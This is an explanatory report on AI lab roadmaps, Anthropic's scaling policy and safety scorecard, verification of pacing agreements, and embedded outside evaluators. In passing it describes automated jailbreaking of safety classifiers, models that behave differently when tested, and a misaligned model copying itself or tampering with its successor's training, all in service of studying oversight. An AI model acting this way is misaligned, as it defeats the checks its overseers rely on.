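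The commitments therefore make financial sense only if Anthropic expects to keep growing quickly. Such commitments could lock AI labs in more firmly than the chip roadmaps locked in chipmakers. A chipmaker that fell behind the roadmap lost sales, but it did not owe anyone money for missing a date. A lab that agreed to slow down might still have to pay for computing power it had ordered expecting faster growth. Shorter contracts would make it easier to slow down, but they cost more. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations that quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts.

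The total alone does not show how locked in the labs are, because that depends on when payments are due and how much it costs to cancel. Labs can also put the same computers to other uses. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, and the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, and by OpenAI's figures total use for this kind of training fell by only about 2 per cent. A lab under a pacing agreement could similarly use its computers to serve customers or do safety research, and the revenue from customers would help cover its payments.

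Contracts also give the industry less information than the chip roadmaps did. Two companies sign them in private, so a firm that makes parts for the supplier may never see the dates. A contract for a gigawatt of computing doesn't list the technical problems that must be solved to deliver it, or show competing suppliers which problems to solve first.

| Schedule | Who wrote it | Whether rivals took part | What it measured | Whether suppliers could act on it | What happened |
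|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip roadmaps (1992–2016) | Chipmakers, suppliers, universities and governments | Yes | Feature size, cost and detailed specifications | Yes | Nodes often came early; the series ended once few leading manufacturers remained |
| OpenAI's research goals (2025) | One lab | No | Research tasks an AI system can do | Not from the goals themselves | OpenAI announced that it had met the first; the second is due in March 2028 |
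| AI Roadmap Institute (2016–18) | GoodAI and its advisers | No leading lab joined as a partner | Stages of skill, without dates | No | Workshops and a prize, but no common roadmap |
| 20-year US roadmap (2019) | A research community led by academics | Not as competing developers | Research priorities and funding needs | No | Some similar but smaller institutes opened |
| Nvidia's chip generations | One chip designer | No, but AMD publishes its own dates | Chips, memory and power | Yes | Blackwell slipped by about a quarter in 2024 |
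| Semiconductor Research Corporation roadmap (2023, revised 2025) | Companies, universities and government laboratories | Yes | Packaging, energy use and complete systems | Mainly for long-term research | Too early to judge |
| Long computing contracts | A lab and a supplier | No | Computing power and money | Yes, if they are party to the contract | Anthropic's spending commitments reached about $895 billion |

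Suppliers can already plan from Nvidia's published schedule and their own contracts, so a shared capability roadmap would add little for them. It would be more useful to rival labs, which know much more about one another's hardware plans than about their research plans. The semiconductor roadmaps probably sped up progress mainly by helping suppliers, so an AI roadmap might not have the same benefit.

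## Published safety roadmaps and how far their goals were met

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, published in February 2026, sets dates for protections, whereas OpenAI's dates were for what its models would be able to do. Like OpenAI's, it is one company's plan rather than a shared roadmap, but Anthropic keeps a public log of the goals it has met, moved or given up, so outsiders can compare the plan with what happened.

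### Goals in place of promises

The roadmap is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to have matching protections ready if a model became capable of a certain kind of harm, and to stop developing and releasing models if it did not. In May 2025 it activated one set of these protections, ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 relies on classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

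Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, no longer contains the promise to stop. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it intends to follow whatever its competitors do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The roadmap gives dates for Anthropic's own plans. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls these dates "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress", not hard commitments. Anthropic can change them, but says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it.

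Anthropic publishes the goals partly because many of them need several departments to work together, and it hopes a public date will be a "forcing function" that stops other work from crowding them out. It also hopes other developers will publish their own goals. The public version leaves out some details to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, but every full-time employee can read the full version.

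Chip suppliers planned around the dates in their industry's roadmaps, but nobody outside Anthropic has to deliver anything by the dates in Anthropic's roadmap, so the roadmap can only affect how fast Anthropic's own staff work.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic dropped the promise to stop because of a collective-action problem, in which parties acting separately do worse than they could by cooperating. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. If one developer stops to build protections while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral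 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some of the protections may also be beyond any single company. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and RAND considers it currently impossible to achieve. Level 4, which would protect weights from most theft by states, now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the industry.

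The third difficulty is that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Evidence this ambiguous gives other companies little reason to stop.

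As in the two-lab game, a lab that expects its rivals to race has good reason not to promise restraint unconditionally. But any lab that believes it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and if they all believe this, none of them pauses. The argument also assumes that a pause would not change what rivals do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for holding back depends on the opposite assumption, and no leading lab has tested either assumption by stopping all its development.

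The old policy may also have discouraged honesty. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had a reason not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The new version kept only a threshold like the higher one.

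In November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met a revised form of that higher threshold. Companies have legal reasons to be frank in such filings, although one would also expect the announcement if making it now had fewer downsides for the company.

### The scorecard

Anthropic made 12 entries in its log between 2 April and 19 October 2026, and had added none by 24 November. The goals and their results were:

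| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as met on 2 April, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; Anthropic set no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| First phase of planning an extremely secure research environment | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" |
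| Build a prototype that traces a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Check training and behaviour against the published principles for its models | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find ways past its own safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Not yet due |
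| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Not yet due; widened in October |

The clearest success is a goal that Anthropic met almost three months early. The company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method that would do at least as well as these hundreds of people combined, and said it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. It then built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from the reward programme against each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission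 in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human programme had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic ran the programme, built the system and judged the contests, and it has not yet published the full account it plans. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological weapons. Beating the best submission on each question is a fair test if the single best attack matters most, but less fair if hundreds of people are useful mainly because they find many different weaknesses.

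The first two goals, to choose and start some projects and to write a report on customers' data, were much easier, and Anthropic had been highly confident of meeting both. The number of goals met is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the company became. The report was supposed to lead to either another goal or an announcement that there would be none. Anthropic announced that there would be none, because it thought its internal processes would drive the work well enough without a public deadline.

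The secure research environment shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge why a company moved a date. Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months because it wanted the staff to work on its broader list of security improvements first. Its rules allow such a change of priorities, but a company that was behind could give the same reason. In May its staff also doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October they had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow down the work, and Anthropic planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. The staff had done little on the physical security that was also in the project description. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the project as "Completed", although the log entry is the more cautious "broadly achieved".

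The retired goal was the only one specifically about alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Anthropic had planned to check its training data and its models' behaviour against its published "constitution", which describes how its Claude models should behave. It did much of this. It kept the constitution up to date and began using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its regular assessments. But it tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than planned.

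Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the check had found nothing that its existing reviews missed. That result could mean either that the data was clean or that the check was weak. Eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy) without its own dated goal, though the plan to monitor all critical development covers part of it.

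In July, Anthropic had already loosened its promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. Under the new wording, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but the change can only make the deadline later.

### A threshold that arrived before the protections

Anthropic wrote in the roadmap that its models might dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and that it expected to achieve most of its goals by then. Anthropic counts the policy's threshold for such acceleration in AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

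Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one. If a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, its combined annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain. A company at double the rate has to achieve that in one year, and doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough.

Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the company's filing. The automated investigations and the monitoring of all critical development were still unfinished and were due seven weeks later, and the security improvements were not due until July 2027. When a leading target in the international chip roadmap moved, the targets that depended on it normally moved too. But two weeks after its announcement,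 Anthropic had not brought forward any of the target dates for its safety work.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the monitoring could be ready before the models that need it. Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give an expected date for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the monitoring will be ready in time.

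The definition of the threshold has also changed since February. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only making up for a slowdown from other causes. The company admits that the idea has been hard to turn into a working definition. A safety roadmap that ties protections to capability has the same measurement problem as a capability roadmap.

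### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay its models under some conditions. They depend on what its competitors are doing and mostly concern "highly capable" models, its term for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

| What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
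| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

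The promises to delay do not cover the case that originally worried Anthropic, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised one.

If two labs are level and both adopt this appendix, the first promise does not apply, because neither has a lead. The second applies to each lab only once the other can show that its own models are safe, so neither has to go first. Both labs could therefore be careful or both could be careless. As in the first version of the two-lab game, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, which the appendix does not ensure.

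To keep these promises, Anthropic would also need information that companies usually keep secret. To know that it has a lead, it would have to know how close each competitor is to having a highly capable model, even one used only internally. For the second promise, it would need to know how well every relevant competitor's protections work. For the third, it would need to know enough about a protection to estimate the cost of copying it. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information and will have to use its best judgment.

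Anthropic's own case suggests how hard that judgment would be. In August it reported that AI progress inside the company had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR had seen the unredacted report and calculated from its figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then, according to Zinner. A competitor with a similar appendix would have only the public version of the report. To judge whether Anthropic was ahead, it would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's wider assessment to avoid helping other developers.

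Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how the company divides its computing power. If every leading lab published these figures, Anthropic could better guess who was close to the threshold, but it would still know little about how well a rival's protections would withstand a determined attacker.

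### The assessment from GovAI, and Anthropic's reply

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but write in their own names. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but became more positive after studying it closely.

Williams and Freund are mainly concerned about the lost promise to pause. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved others to act. The two do not think the loss is enormous, since they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. They say Anthropic used to start from strong future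 protections and could weaken them if others did not follow, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version, which they compare to a student grading their own homework. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the goals in its roadmap. Such a promise would be easier to check than most of the goals, and would have mattered in May, when the company moved people off the secure research environment.

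They value the roadmap because it replaces vague standards for distant capabilities with concrete steps. They welcome the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced with it, in which the company has to assess the overall danger from its models and explain any goals it missed. They also prefer a company that admits what it will not do alone to one that leaves a promise in its policy and then uses the escape clause. A critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the status of the new goals, calling the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

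Anthropic largely accepts that description. It argues that goals without penalties can still work, and its main evidence is the ASL-3 protections, which it says the earlier policy pushed it to develop. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because the earlier policy carried the threat of a pause if the protections were not ready, and the new goals do not. Anthropic also argues that it could have kept its old promises on paper by defining the higher levels of protection loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

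Anthropic assesses its own work and says that few other organisations are in a position to do so. Since February it has allowed more outside review. In April it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and in October it gave outside evaluators much deeper access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. None of these steps provides an outside grade for the roadmap. An outside firm also reviews roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but it does not assess the quality of the results.

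### Safety goals at other labs

Other companies have copied Anthropic before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that had done so by March 2026. Some also built classifiers against biological weapons, as Anthropic had. Companies may be slower to copy goals with deadlines, because the public can criticize them for missing one. In March, Williams and Freund still hoped that other companies would publish roadmaps.

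Three years earlier, OpenAI had set a more ambitious safety goal than any of Anthropic's. In July 2023 it gave a new team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. It also promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, a commitment easier to check than a research result. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said that the team had at times struggled to get enough computing power.

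At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also agreed to a shared deadline, promising to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company was responsible for its own framework, and anyone could see whether it had been published. If Williams and Freund's count is complete, only 12 companies, including Anthropic, had one a year after the deadline, so at least four of the original 16 had not kept the promise. The promise was only to publish a document, and each company could decide how demanding to make it.

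The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is closer in subject to a shared safety roadmap. Researchers from universities, companies and governments in several countries wrote it after a conference in Singapore. They divided the field into assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. They also looked for research that competitors could share because it would benefit them all, much as chipmakers had looked for "precompetitive" technology. But the document lists priorities without setting dates or assigning the work to anyone.

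The chip roadmaps did not assign the work either. The industry could mostly leave suppliers to choose and fund it, because a lithography firm, for example, knew it could sell the machine the roadmap described if it succeeded in building it. Many safety results have no such market. If a researcher finds a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently during tests, the main customers are a few frontier labs, and the result might oblige them to delay a product. A shared safety roadmap would therefore have to name who does each piece of work and who pays for it.

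## Whether a shared roadmap would make AI development easier to verify

Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress, so outsiders mostly have to take its word that it is on schedule. A roadmap written jointly by several labs might make each lab's claims easier to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs publish a table in which no training run exceeds 10²⁷ operations before July 2027, and the best models have a time horizon of about a month by then. If one lab reports a horizon of three months in March, everyone can see that it has departed from the table, because the table gives a declared baseline, a common unit and an expected date for comparison.

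A roadmap only gives people something to compare the facts with, and somebody still has to get the facts. A lab that secretly trained a much larger model could keep reporting a one-month horizon, and its reports would match the roadmap.

The dates also have to be limits, unlike those in the chip roadmaps. Even then, if a lab is four months early, that may only mean the table was a poor forecast, since recent forecasts of AI benchmark results have missed by about as much.

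### Chips on sale and models in use

Anyone who doubted a chipmaker's claims could buy the chip, cut it open and measure its wires under an electron microscope. The maker could hide a new chip until the first sale, but the chip had little effect on the world before then.

A company's staff use an AI model long before it goes on sale, often to help develop the next one, and some models never go on sale. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR dated the Anthropic models it studied by the day most employees could use them. A shared roadmap would need a similar rule for when a model counts as having arrived, as the ITRS had for production.

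Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then a misaligned model might have set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tampered with the training of its successor. Much of the danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. Apollo wants to do this testing from inside the labs, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July break-in at Hugging Face is a good example for its case, because the problem arose long before anyone would have run a final test.

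### What an inspector could check

The most detailed list of methods comes from Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They grade a method "high" if no technical obstacle remains, "medium" if putting it into practice would take significant effort, and "low" if it lacks even a working prototype. These are the grades most relevant to a declared schedule:

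| What the schedule declares | How to check it | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Shipment records from makers and distributors | High |
| | Regular inspections of data centres | High |
| | Location reporting built into the chips | Low |
| How many new chips there will be | Watching for new chip factories | High |
| | Inspections inside factories | Medium |
| What the chips are doing | Monitoring or limits at the data centre | High |
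| | Monitoring software | Low |
| | Monitoring built into the chips | Low |
| What the models can do | Tests by outside organisations or governments | High |
| | An agreed capability threshold | Medium |
| What the researchers are doing | Auditors inside the company | Medium |
| | AI systems that act as auditors | Low |
| | Protected channels for whistleblowers | High |

Counting chips gives an upper limit on what a lab could have trained. Suppose an inspector finds 100,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the lab declares one training run of 10²⁶ operations, that run accounts for about 29 of the 90 days. The lab may have spent the other 61 or so days serving customers, or it may have carried out two more runs of that size without declaring them.

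An inspector has to find out what the chips were doing. One approach is to limit the connections between chips, because training a large model requires many of them to exchange data constantly. Another is to infer the type of work from measurements taken outside the machines. Barnett and colleagues rate this group of methods highly. They are more sceptical of software that analyses what the chips are running, since a lab could more easily tamper with it.

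The grades cover only technology. Monthly inspections of a data centre are technically possible, for example, but the owner or a government has to let the inspector in. Barnett and colleagues were also mainly interested in a halt, which can be much easier to check than a schedule. Under their proposed moratorium on making AI chips, any new advanced chip is a violation. A schedule allows some chips and some training runs, so inspectors have to distinguish them from the forbidden ones.

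The high grade for outside testing also needs some qualification. Running a test is easy enough, but the labs would have to agree on a threshold score, and the title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update says the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. A lab could submit a weaker version of its model to appear on schedule, unless the inspector could see what its staff were using.

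### Checking the rate of progress

A pacing agreement governs speed, so the most direct check would measure the rate of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines such a check for its threshold of doubled progress. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as each of two baselines. The first is the rate the company would expect if AI did not contribute significantly to the research. The second is the fastest rate it has sustained, without such help, over at least three generations of models.

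In the policy's worked example, doubling the rate of progress raises the yearly gain from ninefold to 81-fold. If the lab cannot get chips any faster, its computing power only triples as usual, so the efficiency of its algorithms must improve 27-fold (3 × 27 = 81). An inspector who counted chips and read the electricity meters would see only the usual yearly growth.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration, so the methods readiest for use would have missed the best-documented change of pace so far.

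Anthropic's statement of 10 November that it had met the threshold rested partly on progress it expected from future models. Relying on expected progress makes sense in a warning, which should come early, but it makes the statement harder to verify. An inspector can check an expectation only afterwards, and only if the company wrote down what it expected and by when. A roadmap would at least require the company to give a figure and a date.

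### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best trial of such a check was METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

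Most of the team estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

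These margins are too wide to enforce a limit. An agreement might, for example, forbid progress at more than double the old rate. If later measurements had errors of the same proportion, an estimate would have to be above about 2.5 times the old rate for its whole confidence interval to exceed the limit, and below about 1.4 times for the whole interval to fall under it. With any estimate in between, including METR's 1.9, the lab and its inspector could still dispute whether the lab had complied.

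A declared baseline would have helped here. METR had to reconstruct the normal rate from Anthropic's past, and if the company was unusually slow before late 2025, the later acceleration looks larger than it was. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the labs had agreed in 2024 which models and tests to count and what rate to expect, METR would have had fewer choices to make, and everybody would have been using the same method, even if it was a bad one.

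Estimating how much of the acceleration came from AI is harder still. METR's tentative guess was about 80 per cent, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The problems included the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

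Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check that judgment against the evidence Anthropic redacted. Seeing that evidence might not have settled the question, because METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

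Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. This was perhaps the most discouraging part of the trial for anyone who wants to verify a slowdown, because Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on capability research depends on that split.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". In October, the company announced that six METR employees had begun work with company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like" and says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

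OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. One of the four agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms of three of the arrangements differ considerably:

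| Evaluator | Scope | Rights to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, by six staff | Anthropic has no veto but can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, by six staff over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
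| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work, over six weeks from early December | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but the public version of the report will contain nothing about that model. The unredacted version will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

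Apollo faces a different restriction. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

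METR will also work at OpenAI, to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

The OpenAI assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which matter for a safety roadmap. None covers the pace of progress, so they would not show whether the company was ahead of a capability schedule. Embedding staff could be the key step in verifying a pacing agreement, as Amodei hopes, but somebody would first have to ask those staff to measure pace and how the company uses its computing power.

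They would also have to be independent enough for rivals to believe them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff, and it has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. He also objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

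METR's record answers part of this. It rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic risk report, and in November it thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold that the company had said it had not crossed. During the November assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. But Gyges is right about authority. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions, and a bank supervisor does not have that worry.

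Access and independence may not be enough for rivals either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. A shared roadmap could help most with repeatable tests, because evaluators at different companies could then report in the same units.

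### What a checker learns, a rival could use

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could speed up other developers. That reason is convenient for the company, since nobody outside can test it, but it is also plausible. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Chip roadmaps put this kind of detail in the rows beneath the headline target, where each supplier found out what it had to solve next.

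A capability roadmap as detailed as the chip industry's would therefore publish much of what Anthropic hid. It would give inspectors an excellent baseline, but also give every competitor a guide to the next improvements. A table with only headline results would reveal less, but an inspector would struggle to tell whether a lab ahead of schedule had broken a promise or found a better algorithm. In some of the race models, just learning that a rival is close makes developers less careful.

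States have dealt with this problem by limiting how much an inspector can see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members could fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, with resolutions fixed in advance, and could even insist on supplying the aircraft (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

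An AI equivalent might let an evaluator see everything but publish only whether a training run was within its declared size, or whether progress was above an agreed rate. This would protect secrets better than a detailed public table. It would work best for quantities that can be measured clearly, such as the number of operations in a run. The measured rate of progress depended heavily on METR's choices, so a "yes" or "no" would hide most of what a sceptical rival needed to know.

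One evaluator could also work at several labs. METR will soon have seen inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare them without passing either company's methods to the other. Both companies would have to trust it with their secrets, and a single leak could end the arrangement.

### Safety work that rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask a similar question about states, mainly the United States and China. They look for areas of technical safety research in which countries could cooperate without too much risk. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities generally or help one side catch up. It might also expose secrets or let a partner hide a backdoor in shared software.

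Some safety research carries these risks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was a safety technique that also made models more useful. Tests of whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons may contain information that a government would never give a rival.

They judge two areas particularly suitable for cooperation: research on verification mechanisms, and shared protocols for safety work. Both kinds of work can draw on precedents from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the United States also shared the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, which were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Whether a method can be shared without revealing sensitive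 technology may be a useful test for AI as well, since a method of counting operations reveals much less than a method of training a better model.

Verification tools may therefore be the best subject for a shared roadmap between rivals. Barnett and colleagues want governments to develop them before anyone needs them, and several of the methods with low grades depend on new hardware. A chip that could report its location or prove what work it had done would require chip designers, manufacturers and data-centre operators to be ready at about the same time, as each new semiconductor node did. Chipmakers wanted smaller features and paid for them, but few customers would pay extra for a chip that reports on them. Suppliers would probably need a government to require such chips before they took the roadmap's dates seriously.

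## Whether rival AI companies can agree on a slower schedule

In January 2026, Dario Amodei thought slowing AI development was impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, according to Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026). By September he had asked the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of three rival companies had agreed with him the same day. By early December, his company and the other three had still not announced an agreement on how fast to go.

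### From a petition to an essay

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. By June 2026 Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

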